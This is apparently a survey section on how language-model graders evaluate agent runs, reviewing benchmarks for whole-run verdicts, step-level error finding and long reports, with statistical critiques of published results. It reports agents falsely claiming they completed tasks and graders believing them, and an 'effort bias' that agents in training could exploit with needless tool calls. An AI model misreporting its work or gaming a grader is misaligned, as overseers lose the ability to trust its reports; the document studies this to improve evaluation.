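GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was therefore about 83% on both WebArena and VisualWebArena and 75% on WorkArena++, while the rules scored 72%, 77% and 69% respectively. GPT-4o was better by this measure on all three benchmarks, but the rules are still preferable if a team mainly wants to keep failed runs out of its training data.

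WorkArena++ has the most complex tasks of the three, each combining several sub-tasks. GPT-4o was less accurate there because it rejected nearly half of the successful runs. It passed a smaller share of failures than on WebArena, but its precision was lower (63% against 70%) because so few runs had succeeded. Its recall is uncertain because it was measured on only 52 successes, some of which may be mislabelled. If the experts wrongly marked 5% of the failures as successes, nearly a third of those 52 would really be failures. The benchmarks also use different websites and kinds of task, so length may not explain the difference.

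The GPT-4o grader's leniency varied by agent. On WebArena, it estimated that the GPT-4o agent succeeded in 50% of runs and the Qwen2.5-VL agent in 53%. The experts put these rates at 42% and 33%, so the grader reversed the order of the two agents. The rules also reversed the order.

### Believing the agent

Many of GPT-4o's mistakes came from accepting the agent's account of what it had done. In one run, the user wanted the product page for the item in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second item in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one. The grader, which had no screenshot, repeated the agent's description and passed the run.

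In another case, a user wanted a search filter that included a particular ID. The agent tried several times without success, then wrote that it had applied the filter. The grader also wrote that the agent had applied it.

Other grading mistakes came from missing part of the request. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the grader wrote that the agent had purchased it.

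Giving the grader more evidence didn't reliably help. Lù and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini with the final accessibility tree, the final screenshot, both or neither. Its precision on success ranged only from 60.7% with neither to 64.5% with the screenshot alone, and adding the tree to the screenshot lowered it to 62.1%. The grader seems to have relied mostly on the agent's thoughts and actions, which were in every prompt.

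The effect on detecting repetition was much larger. The share of runs with repetition that the grader caught fell from 59% with neither view of the final page to 17% with both, although its flags were more often correct (93% against 78%). A final page gives little evidence of whether an agent repeated itself earlier, so the added material may have distracted the grader from the sequence of actions.

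These graders are models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be less easily misled.

### An apparent ceiling on tool-calling plans

Verma and colleagues used a program instead of experts to supply the labels. Each of their 3,808 tasks gives an agent a request and 8 to 19 tools, and the correct plan uses two to five of them. The program compares the agent's calls with the correct ones and scores four qualities between 0 and 1: the choice of tools, the argument names, the order of the calls, and how much of the request the calls address. A model grader then scores the same four qualities as 0, 0.5 or 1.

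Verma and colleagues measure agreement between the program and the grader as 1 − |p − ℓ|, where p is the program's score and ℓ is the grader's. They average this over qualities and tasks and call the result "alignment". They also rewrote every request in three versions, from clear to vague, without changing the correct calls.

Alignment was lower on the hard version than on the easy one for every combination of agent and grader. When graders judged hard requests without seeing the correct calls, their average alignment across five agents was between 77.9% and 79.7%, even though they ranged from a 20-billion-parameter open model to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Individual agent-grader combinations varied more, from 69.0% to 84.6%. Combining all six graders did no better than using the best one alone. Verma and colleagues describe a ceiling of 77% to 82% that stronger graders can't overcome.

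However, a grader could score nearly as well by giving every plan full marks without reading it. ℓ would then always be 1, and the agreement would equal p, the agent's own score from the program. The table compares this strategy with the six graders on hard requests.

| Agent that made the plans | Alignment from giving full marks to everything | Alignment of the six graders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.5% | 83.3–84.6% |
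| Qwen3 32B | 80.0% | 81.1–81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 75.9–79.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 78.4–81.2% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.5% | 69.0–73.3% |

On the plans from Llama 3.3 70B, the graders did no better than giving every plan full marks. The instructions probably contributed to this by setting the default score to 1. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to 0.5, average alignment rose by 5.6 points on SmolLM3's plans and 4.1 points on Llama 3.1 8B's, but by at most one point on the other agents' plans. Much of the apparent ceiling therefore reflects the quality of the agents' plans and the prompt's scoring instructions.

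Including the correct calls in the prompt helped some graders and hurt others. On average, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's alignment by 3.9 points and GPT-5.4's by 1.5, while QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B improved. In one example, a user asked for the growth rate of bacteria in a cheese, a safe storage temperature and the resulting shelf life, but the agent left out the shelf-life call. With the correct calls in the prompt, Gemini gave full marks for the order of the calls. Without them, it deducted half the marks for a redundant call and did not deduct any for the missing one.

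Verma and colleagues attribute the loss to anchoring, in which the grader relies on the reference instead of checking the plan. To test this, they replaced the correct calls in the reference with calls from a different task. On hard requests, Gemini's alignment was 78.9% with either the right or the wrong reference, compared with 84.6% with none. But a grader that held plans to the wrong reference should have rejected most good ones, so the result fits better with the presence of any reference changing how Gemini scored. The comparison is rough, because the main results give 82.2%, not 78.9%, for the same grader, agent and difficulty with the right reference.

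The program's scores aren't perfect either. One annotator checked them on 120 hard requests and agreed with 92.7%. The annotator accepted valid extra arguments that the program had penalised. When the prompt included the correct calls, all six graders agreed less with the annotator than with the program, by an average of 6.9 points.

The correct plans are equally short in all three versions, so the decline in this experiment comes from vaguer requests. Verdicts on whole transcripts can therefore get worse without any increase in length.

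### Preferences over very long contexts

Some tests of reward models, which supply scores or preferences for training other models, use much longer inputs. *LONGRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces Long-RewardBench, a test set with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. A grader reads a question, a long context and two answers, then picks the answer that the context better supports. The context is source material, not an agent's run, but the grader still has to find scattered evidence before giving one verdict.

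Tang and colleagues tested four graders in seven length bands, with 150 pairs in each band. Below 1,000 tokens, most did well, and Skywork-Critic 70B scored close to 100% on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, all four fell below 50%, the score expected from guessing, and none recovered consistently on longer contexts. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B got every pair wrong on the synthetic reasoning task.

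Guessing would be very unlikely to get all 150 pairs wrong. The errors may be partly because graders often stopped following the required answer format on long inputs. They also gave verdicts that ignored the context, or explanations that contradicted the verdict. When the explanation contradicted the verdict, the grader may have judged the answers correctly but failed to report that judgment.

Two standard methods of extending a model's context window made a 7-billion-parameter grader more accurate on long inputs but considerably less accurate on short ones. Tang and colleagues had more success training on examples designed for long-context grading. They picked out the passages needed for a verdict, had a strong model grade on those alone, and then padded the context to full length with the discarded text. After this and a second round of training on consistent explanations, Qwen3 8B's average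 across the test set rose from 31.3% to 43.9%, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40.9%. Guessing would average 37.5% on the test set, which includes ranking tasks with up to four answers.

Tang and colleagues produced the labels by ranking the answers with automatic measures suited to each task, such as ROUGE-L for summaries, which counts wording shared with a reference text. A grader could therefore lose points for preferring a better summary that is worded differently from the reference.

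A later test set, *MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), gave less bleak results. It tested 13 models as graders on 2,400 pairs of runs, with contexts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. In each run, a model works through a long text or conversation in pieces, keeping notes as it goes. The grader sees the original material, both sets of notes and the final results, and chooses the better run. This is closer to grading a trajectory, because each note depends on the ones before it.

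Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average, at 74.8%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 71.6%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 57.6% and Qwen3 8B scored 57.3%. In the earlier test, both models had fallen below 50% once the context reached 4,000 tokens, but every context in the new test was at least 8,000 tokens long. Long input alone can't explain the earlier drop, so the task, the labels or the answer format must have contributed.

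Accuracy depended heavily on the type of fault. For notes made in sequence, Claude Opus 4.5 chose correctly in 91% of pairs when the worse run had lost vital information, but in 48% when the worse run had irrelevant information added to its notes. Accuracy was higher for missing information even though those pairs had longer contexts, with 41% at 64,000 tokens or more, compared with 26% of the pairs with added noise. Some of the low scores on noise may come from the labels, since the researchers treated a run with noise as worse even if the noise did little damage.

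### The reported collapse above 32,000 tokens

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Plan-RewardBench, a test set of 1,171 pairs of tool-using agent runs. Both runs in a pair have the same request and tools, so the grader has to judge only how well each agent carried out the task.

About 70% of the runs are ordinary attempts by various models. The researchers altered the rest, for example by dropping a constraint, changing a number or making the agent repeat a failed call. Some altered runs differ from a good run only in the agent's written text.

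Wang and colleagues tested general language models and specialised graders. Some of the specialised graders are scalar reward models, which score each run separately, and the run with the higher score wins. For models that read both runs, the researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The table shows three of the strongest graders.

| Type of task | Pairs | Mean tokens per run | Qwen-Plus | GPT-5 | Inf-ORM 70B (scalar) |
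|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, single-turn, easy | 144 | 1,220 | 84.6% | 83.9% | 79.9% |
| Planning, single-turn, hard | 158 | 4,350 | 74.7% | 62.2% | 74.1% |
| Planning, multi-turn, easy | 109 | 3,420 | 68.4% | 64.0% | 70.3% |
| Planning, multi-turn, hard | 73 | 6,540 | 68.8% | 45.8% | 65.0% |
| Recovering from errors | 361 | 4,500 | 73.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| Tools irrelevant or unavailable | 275 | 1,360 | 63.7% | 69.7% | 66.9% |
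| Refusing unsafe requests | 51 | 1,730 | 55.9% | 84.8% | 58.5% |

Qwen-Plus had the best average, 69.96%. The average weights each row equally, so the 51 safety pairs count as much as the 361 recovery pairs. Qwen-Plus led the next model by 0.39 points, and changing its verdicts on two safety pairs would move its average by more than that.

In planning, GPT-5 was much worse on hard multi-turn tasks than on easy ones, but Qwen-Plus scored about the same on both, even though the hard runs were nearly twice as long. Wang and colleagues define "hard" by both the number of turns and the complexity of the constraints, so we can't use these results to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

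Wang and colleagues found that graders' accuracy was stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens but fell sharply above 32,000, with several graders scoring below chance. Accuracy fell most steeply for graders that read two runs at once. The researchers suggest that this is because the second run doubles the load.

Few pairs of runs can reach the longest bin, which starts at 32,000 tokens. The average run in every category is under 7,000 tokens, and the longest in the test set is 29,622, including the tool descriptions. Two runs together can pass 32,000 tokens only if both are close to the longest in their category or one is exceptionally long.

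A small bin makes the fall hard to interpret. With 20 pairs, for example, the 95% margin of error around 50% would be about 22 points. If the graders were only guessing on the longest pairs, about half the graders would score below 50% by luck, so "several below chance" would be unsurprising. The graders may still have lost accuracy, but the result is weak evidence of a collapse.

Wang and colleagues' breakdown by number of turns doesn't show the same collapse.

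| Turns in the run | Language models comparing two runs | Scalar reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

The language models were more accurate on runs of 31 turns or more than on runs of five or fewer. The scalar models were less accurate on the longer runs, although they read only one run at a time. This is the reverse of the pattern by token length. One of the figures for the longest runs may be wrong, since the published overall accuracy is 57.5% but the two groups average 58.9%, and in every other row the two numbers match. If the language models' true figure were 63.0%, which would make the row consistent, it would still be higher than their score on the shortest runs.

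The mix of tasks also changes with the number of turns. Tasks where tools are irrelevant or unavailable average 2.2 turns, while hard multi-turn planning tasks average 20.9. The peak at 16 to 20 turns may therefore come from the kinds of task in that range.

The labels are based on scores from 1 to 5 that a panel of models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, gave each run. The researchers paired higher-scoring runs with lower-scoring ones, discarded cases that remained ambiguous after a second review, and kept only the pairs on which a further model comparison agreed. This makes obvious mislabelling less likely, but it also removes difficult pairs and may favour graders that share the panel's tendencies.

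People then audited 291 of the pairs, with two annotators independently choosing the better run. The kappa between annotators ranged from 0.71 on complex planning to 0.86 on safety, but it does not measure how often they agreed with the panel. The labels may be less certain for planning, which had the lowest agreement and includes the category with the longest average runs.

### Why a score can fall below chance

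A grader scores reliably below 50% only if its choices tend to go against the labels. For example, if it guesses on 70% of pairs and a misleading feature makes it pick the worse run on the other 30%, it will score 35% on average. With more pairs, a random grader's score gets closer to 50%, while the misled grader's score stays near 35%.

Position bias can't explain this result in Plan-RewardBench, because each pair of runs is graded in both orders. A grader that always picks the first run would be right in one order and wrong in the other, which averages to exactly 50%. Something in the runs themselves must be misleading the grader.

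Wang and colleagues describe an "effort bias" in graders. When no tool is relevant, an agent should answer directly, but graders often prefer one that makes needless tool calls, apparently because the calls look like more thorough work. An agent in training could exploit this by adding calls that don't help the user.

Changes to the user's request can mislead graders in a similar way. Suppose a user asks for a hotel in Paris for under €200, then lowers the limit to €120. One agent completes the original search perfectly, while another starts again with the new limit. A grader that misses the change may prefer the first agent because its transcript shows a tidy series of successful calls. Wang and colleagues found that weaker graders often rewarded agents for finishing a plan the user had already changed.

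Some graders gave credit for retrying a failed call even when the agent changed nothing. In long safety cases, some overlooked a violation at the end of the run after many harmless turns. Longer runs can contain more useless calls, outdated constraints and reassuring early steps, so these biases could grow with length even if the grader can find every relevant line.

This part of the analysis is qualitative, so it can't show how much of the reported fall comes from bias. The scores suggest that effort bias isn't dominant. All 12 general language models scored above 50% on the tasks where tools were irrelevant or unavailable, though the weakest was above by less than half a percentage point. If the models had consistently preferred needless calls, many would have scored below 50%.

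A score below 50% can also come from unreadable answers, because MemoryRewardBench counts an output as wrong if its software can't read it. A grader that is right 70% of the time when it gives a readable answer, but gives an unreadable one on 40% of pairs, will score 42%. That grader needs a more reliable output format, whereas a biased grader needs different instructions or training.

Small samples are a third possible cause. GPT-5's 45.8% on hard multi-turn planning comes from 73 pairs, and a grader guessing at random could easily score between 39% and 61% on that many.

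### Where whole-run verdicts still help

A grader that makes mistakes can still help choose among several attempts at a task. Wang and colleagues had a Qwen3 32B agent make four attempts at each task in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a separate test of tool use. Picking an attempt at random gave a score of 49.3%, and always picking the best one would have given 61.5%. Letting Qwen-Plus choose gave 55.1%, nearly half of the possible improvement. Llama-3.2-8B, which had scored close to chance on Plan-RewardBench, gave almost no improvement over random picking.

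Developers can also combine the verdict with a programmatic state check. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that work from images in simulated phone apps. In each of its 258 main scenarios, a program checks whether the apps' data changed as the task required. A model grader with a rubric judges how the agent behaved, and another checks that the simulated user behaved coherently, since an agent may fail because the user gave it contradictory instructions.

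The program catches a fault that is easy to miss in a transcript. Ma and colleagues found that 53% of failures came from misreading an image when the rest of the workflow was correct. An agent might read a price of $18 as $13, then do the right calculation and make the right sequence of calls. The run will look consistent to a grader that relies on the agent's text, but the program will detect the wrong amount when it checks the final data.

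## Finding the step that went wrong

Developers need a grader to find where a run went wrong, because a verdict that it failed doesn't show them what to fix. Step-level grades can also help in training, because the algorithm can then penalise one bad step out of 40 without penalising the rest.

Researchers may ask a grader to label every step, list all the errors with their locations, or name a single step, which can be either the first error or the decisive one. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Suppose an agent misreads a date at step 4, corrects itself at step 6, then opens the wrong file at step 20 and never recovers. The first error is at step 4, and the decisive error is at step 20.

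A grader can give the right pass/fail verdict for the wrong reason, such as by blaming a harmless step 12 for a failure that began at step 30. It is less likely to name the right step by luck, since a 50-step run has 50 possible answers.

### Why long runs make this harder

Suppose a grader reads a run from the beginning, judges each step, and stops at the first one it flags. Let f be the probability that it flags a correct step, and r the probability that it flags the first faulty step when it gets there. To name a first error at step k, the grader has to let all k − 1 correct steps pass and then flag step k:

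P(names the right step) = r(1 − f)^(k−1)

The table shows the results for a fairly good grader, with r = 0.8 and f = 0.02. It also shows how often the grader flags anything up to and including the faulty step, and how often it flags anything in an error-free run of the same length.

| Step of the first error (k) | Names the right step | Flags the faulty run by step k | Flags an error-free run of k steps |
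|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 2% |
| 5 | 74% | 82% | 10% |
| 10 | 67% | 83% | 18% |
| 25 | 49% | 88% | 40% |
| 50 | 30% | 93% | 64% |
| 100 | 11% | 97% | 87% |

When the error is at step 50, the grader flags the faulty run 93% of the time but identifies the right step only 30% of the time. Most of its flags are false alarms on earlier steps. It also flags 64% of error-free runs of this length. A grader that judges the whole run at once makes only one decision, so its false alarms don't have to build up over many steps.

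Better detection can't solve the problem, because even a grader that caught every error it reached (r = 1) would name an error at step 50 only 37% of the time. To do as well at step 50 as it does at step 5, it would need a false-flag rate of about 0.16%, or one false flag in 600 correct steps. Tests on short runs can't easily confirm a rate that low. Mohammadi's step-by-step grader flagged none of 100 clean runs, but at six steps per run that is only 600 steps, so its false-flag rate could still be as high as 0.6%. At that rate, it would fail to name a quarter of the errors at step 50.

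The formula assumes that f and r are the same at every step and that the grader's mistakes are independent, but false flags may cluster. A grader that misinterprets a company's refund policy might flag many correct steps in refund cases and none elsewhere. If f is 20% in a tenth of runs and zero in the rest, f still averages 2%, but the grader identifies an error at step 50 about 72% of the time instead of 30%.

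Long runs are also harder for other reasons that the formula leaves out. The detection rate r may fall if recognising the error at step 50 requires remembering a detail from step 3. A grader that sees the whole run before choosing a step also doesn't stop at the first one that looks wrong. It can use later steps as evidence, but it may confuse an error with its consequences.

The formula depends only on the error's position, so the length of the run doesn't matter. An error at step 2 is as easy to name in a 100-step run as in a 10-step run, at least for a grader that stops when it flags something.

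### The first tests on failed runs

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs on which *DeFA* and other methods were later tested. The runs come from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several model-driven agents take turns. An algorithm designed 126 of these systems, each for one question, and their runs have at most 10 steps. The other system, Magentic-One, is hand-built, and its runs have up to 130 steps.

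Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled those cases by discussion. The task is hard partly because the definition requires an annotator to judge whether the agents would have succeeded if one step had been different.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the decisive step. In the first, GPT-4o read the whole run at once. In the second, it read the run step by step and stopped at the first step it flagged, as in the derivation above. In the third, binary search, it judged which half of the run contained the error, then repeated the process on that half. The table averages results from tests in which GPT-4o had the correct answer to the agents' task and tests in which it did not.

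| Method | Exact step, algorithm-designed systems | Exact step, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run at once | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Binary search | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |

Step-by-step reading had the best average accuracy at finding the faulty step, 14.2%, but it barely beat guessing on the short runs. Reading the whole run at once did worse than guessing on those runs. That method was much better at naming the responsible agent than at finding the step, with about 54% accuracy, because there are fewer agents than steps and evidence about an agent is spread across its turns.

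Reading the whole run at once was also better for getting close to the error. On the hand-built system's runs, it came within five steps of the error 43% of the time, compared with 34% for step-by-step reading. Zhang and colleagues combined the two methods by using the whole run to pick the agent at fault and then checking only that agent's steps. This raised accuracy at finding the exact step to 12.3% on these runs, but took nearly nine times as many tokens as reading the run once.

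Accuracy fell as the hand-built system's runs got longer, and was near zero for all three methods on runs of 93 to 130 steps. But there are only 58 hand-built runs in total, so an accuracy of 7% to 9% means four or five correct answers. That is too few to show how accuracy declines across five length groups, and a group with no correct answers would be unsurprising even if length had no effect.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), another early test, used much longer records. It contains 148 logs of agents answering research questions from the GAIA benchmark or fixing software from SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports. The grader had to list every error, with its location and type, rather than name one step. Annotators found 841 errors, nearly six per log, ranging from badly formatted output to invented tool results and failed connections to outside services.

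The best model in May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a joint score of 11% for getting both the location and the type of error right. This is roughly the unweighted average of its scores on the GAIA logs (18.3%) and the SWE-bench logs (5.0%). There are about four times as many GAIA logs, so weighting by the number of logs would give between 15% and 16%.

Much of the difficulty was naming the type of error. On the GAIA logs, Gemini scored 54.6% for location alone, three times its score for identifying both location and type. Almost every model scored zero on detecting failures to keep track of earlier context, but most did better at spotting statements the agent had made up.

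The logs were also long. By OpenAI's token count, they averaged about 287,000 tokens for GAIA and 617,000 for SWE-bench, and the longest had 7.5 million. Three of the eight models couldn't process the SWE-bench logs at all. Location scores fell as input length increased, with a correlation of −0.38. This correlation doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the longer SWE-bench logs also come from a different agent, which Deshpande and colleagues gave extra constraints to provoke mistakes.

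### Labelling every step

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains human labels for all 8,509 agent steps in 1,000 runs. The tasks are GAIA questions, simpler research questions from HotpotQA, function-calling tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, and customer-service conversations from τ²-bench. A step gets +1 if it is correct and moves the task forward, −1 if it is wrong or harmful, and 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, such as opening a valid link that turns out to be dead.

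The labels follow an error-propagation rule. Once an agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. For example, if an agent looks up the wrong customer, then reads that customer's order correctly and quotes the right price from it, all three steps get −1.

This rule creates a gap between two measures of accuracy. Step accuracy is the share of steps that the grader labels correctly. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which it finds the first −1, or correctly finds none. If a grader fails to flag the wrong lookup but rejects the next two steps, it gets two of the three labels right but doesn't find the first error.

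The best of 20 graders, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned on, averaged 81.6% on step accuracy and 65.8% on first-error accuracy. High step accuracy means less on datasets where most steps are correct. On the function-calling tasks, a grader that labelled every step +1 (correct) would score roughly 77%, based on the published shares of correct steps, and only three of the 20 graders scored higher. On GAIA, where most steps are wrong or neutral, that grader would score about 38%, while Gemini scored 79.7%.

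Fan and colleagues found that Gemini and the best open model both gave +1 too often. Neutral steps were the hardest to label, and the graders often mistook them for progress. Whether a search was useful may depend on what the agent does with the results several steps later. A bias toward approval lowers r in the formula. The grader then misses the first error and names a later step, or finds no error at all.

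On the longest quarter of runs in each dataset, step accuracy was 3.8 to 13.5 points lower, depending on the grader, and first-error accuracy was 10.8 to 21.7 points lower. This matches the prediction that finding the first error is more sensitive to length than labelling steps is.

The runs counted as long here are still fairly short. In HotpotQA, only about 7% of runs have eight steps or more, so most of the longest quarter have fewer than eight. In τ²-bench, which has the longest runs on average, the longest quarter starts at around 15 steps. The results therefore can't show how the same graders would do on runs of several hundred steps.

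The drop may also have other causes. Failed runs are longer than successful ones in every dataset except the function-calling tasks, so graders that lean toward approval will probably do worse on the longest quarter even if length doesn't affect them. In HotpotQA and GAIA, many first errors are at step 1, so a build-up of false alarms on earlier steps can't explain a failure to find them.

The labels are fairly reliable. Two experts labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767. They could see labels suggested by three models, which may have influenced them. When a separate group labelled 100 runs without suggestions, it agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps. Gemini scored highest even though it supplied none of the suggestions, so their influence on the experts doesn't explain its lead.

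Step labels can be useful even when they are imperfect. Fan and colleagues had graders choose among eight attempts at each of several GAIA tasks. When DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning chose using only its verdict on the outcome, 56.6% of the chosen attempts were correct. This rose to 64.2% when it also used its step labels to decide among the attempts it had passed, but was 50.9% when it judged each step separately, without carrying errors forward. The percentages are consistent with a set of 53 tasks, so the 64.2% result would be four tasks better than the first and seven better than the last. A weaker grader did slightly better without carrying errors forward.

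### Tracing an error through the run

An error can occur many steps before its visible effect, so *DeFA* maps the dependencies between steps before searching for the error.

The method has four stages:

1. It builds a graph of the run, with a link wherever one step uses another. Some links come from fixed patterns, such as a tool request and its result. A model finds the others, such as a calculation that uses a number from an earlier page.
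2. A model goes through the run and picks out steps that might have contributed to the failure.
3. Starting from those candidates, the model traces each problem back to its source and forward to its effects. This can add steps that looked harmless on their own.
4. A model compares the remaining steps and asks which one, if done correctly, would have turned the failure into a success.

DeFA divides the record of a long run into segments. The model reads one segment in full alongside summaries of all the others, so it can check details in the context of the whole run.

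In one Who&When run, the task was to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12, another compared the lists at step 16, and the answer given at step 19 was five instead of six. The graph links these three steps. The ranking from step 12 included the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, in tenth place, but the agent at step 16 left it out. The method therefore attributed the error to step 16, which matches the human label.

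With GLM-5.2, an open model, the method identified the exact step in 52.7% of all Who&When runs. The best competing method reached 43.5% with the same model. Newer models account for only part of the progress since 2025, and better methods account for the rest. The step-by-step approach scored about 16% with GPT-4o, weighted by the number of runs, and the same basic approach scored 27.2% with GLM-5.2.

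The method's accuracy was 52.7%. The correct step was among the final candidates in 83.2% of runs, so the method chose the wrong candidate more often than it overlooked the right one. Accuracy fell to 40.2% when the researchers kept the same candidates but removed the links that showed how errors spread, and to 44.6% when they processed each run in one piece.

DeFA's advantage nearly disappears when a rough location is enough. With GLM-5.2, DeFA came within three steps of the labelled error in 71.7% of runs, compared with 68.5% for a single prompt containing the whole run. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the single prompt did better, at 72.8% to DeFA's 69.0%. A developer who will read the surrounding steps anyway may gain little from DeFA, while a training algorithm that penalises one particular step would gain more.

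On runs of 33 to 130 steps, the method was right on five of 29 (17.2%), so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 35%. On runs of 11 to 32 steps, it was right on 11 of 24 (46%). The difference is 29 points with a margin of error of about 24, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop, though its size is very uncertain. Some of the answers marked wrong may also be defensible, given how unsure the annotators were.

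Accuracy was much higher on Who&When Pro, a newer set in which researchers inserted the errors. DeFA identified the exact step in 80.3% of 300 text runs. Giving a model the whole run in a single prompt identified it in 69.7%, compared with 17.9% on the original set. Runs in the newer set may be shorter, since its middle length group covers only six to eight steps. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, as Mohammadi found with planted early stops.

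### Checking progress against subgoals

Grading is easier when the grader knows what should have happened at each stage. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. It divides 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, such as creating a spreadsheet, adding totals and inserting a chart. The agent must complete them in order.

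For each step, the grader judges which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. A developer can then see how far the agent got and where it stopped making progress. An average run has 55 steps and about nine subgoals, so this narrows the problem to a stretch of around six steps.

Wang and colleagues first asked the model about each pair of step and subgoal separately, which took thousands of calls for a long run. They then went through the steps in order and told the model which subgoals the earlier steps had targeted. This took fewer calls, but each call had to wait for the previous one to finish. Their final design gives the grader the whole run in one request, including the agent's reasoning, its actions and a screenshot for every step. They also tell the grader that each step can target only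 the current subgoal or the next one. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could accept requests this large, which could include hundreds of screenshots.

The researchers compared the graders with human labels using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so a grader can't score well by always giving the more common answer. They scored later questions only on steps where the grader got the earlier ones right. The table shows scores for the strongest grader, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, and for a human reviewer who labelled the runs independently.

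| Question about each step | GPT-5.6 Sol | Human reviewer | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 97.0 | 98.4 | 0.987 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 | 0.847 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 | 0.869 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 | 0.940 |

The grader was nearly as good as the reviewer at tracking which subgoal the agent was on and when the agent finished it. Over a whole run, the grader was right about whether the agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the reviewer. A grader that marked every subgoal as complete would have been right about 65% of the time.

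The grader was much worse at recognising when a subgoal was impossible, for example because a menu lacked the required option. People judged the subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of steps, but the grader did so in only 5.1%. Reasoning made this worse, as the same model marked 9.7% of steps as infeasible with reasoning turned off. A developer relying on these grades could blame the agent for failing at an impossible subgoal.

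People also agreed less often about feasibility and progress, so part of the gap may reflect unclear cases. If an agent adds a feature but introduces a bug, people can reasonably disagree about whether it made progress. Human agreement may also be slightly overstated. Annotators revised their labels after feedback from the reviewers, and it is unclear whether the comparison uses the original or revised labels.

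These runs, with up to 149 steps, are longer than nearly all those in AgentProcessBench, yet the grader was right about most subgoals. By contrast, DeFA named the decisive error in fewer than a fifth of the Who&When runs of 33 steps or more. A grader checking subgoals has a list of what to look for, and can often confirm something like the existence of a chart from one screenshot. Naming the decisive error requires a different kind of judgement, about whether the run would have succeeded if the agent had chosen differently at step 16.

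This comparison suggests that graders can judge long runs accurately when the questions are specific and the evidence is easy to see. It doesn't rule out an effect of length, because Wang and colleagues report the graders' accuracy only as an average over runs of all lengths.

### Right about the step, wrong about the reason

Developers often use a grader's explanation to decide what to change, so a bad explanation can do harm even when the grader has flagged the right step. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) tested explanations by having open models grade agents step by step on customer-service and data-analysis tasks. The grader wrote a short critique of each step it flagged. Professional data scientists then decided whether the critique was correct, whether the grader had flagged a real error but explained it badly, or whether it should not have flagged the step.

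About 88% of the strongest grader's flags marked real errors, and about 65% both marked a real error and explained it correctly. So roughly one in four of its correct flags came with a wrong or inadequate explanation. More capable graders did better on both measures, as did graders that spent more effort on reasoning.

Checking only the flagged step would count all of those cases as successes. Training a grader on such a check would reward bad explanations if they came with the right location. Pisupati and colleagues suggest instead training a second model on their labels to check critiques.

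The annotators reviewed only the errors that graders flagged, so the results measure precision and can't show how many errors the graders missed. The annotators could also see the rest of each run, while the graders saw only what came before the step, so some flags that looked mistaken in hindsight may have been reasonable at the time. On the other hand, reading a confidently worded critique first may have made annotators more willing to accept it.

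Even a grader with 88% precision can often fail to find the first error in a long run. Suppose a tenth of all steps are faulty and the grader catches 80% of them. For 88% of its flags to be correct, it must wrongly flag about 1.2% of the good steps. The earlier formula implies that it would correctly identify a first error at step 50 only 44% of the time. If a quarter of those correct answers came with a bad explanation, the developer would get both the right step and the right reason in about a third of such runs.

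## Grading long reports

Many long reports now come from deep research agents, which search the web or a collection of papers and write up their findings with citations. These reports rarely go wrong at a single step. Their faults can run through many pages, and some are omissions.

### What a report demands of a grader

To find what a report leaves out, a grader has to compare it with the request. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked how countries in Europe, Asia and the Americas became developed nations after the Second World War. The report covered West Germany and Japan in depth but gave the Americas only a short note. Every paragraph may be accurate, so a grader who reads only the report, however closely, will miss the gap.

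Checking citations requires evidence from outside the report. In another example, a report gave market shares of 35%, 25% and 15% for three video editing programs, citing mostly market overviews and software reviews. The report looks well sourced, but a grader would have to open those pages to find out whether they contain the figures.

Checking whether a report's passages agree with each other takes many comparisons. A report with 40 passages has 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs that could contradict each other, and a report twice as long has 3,160.

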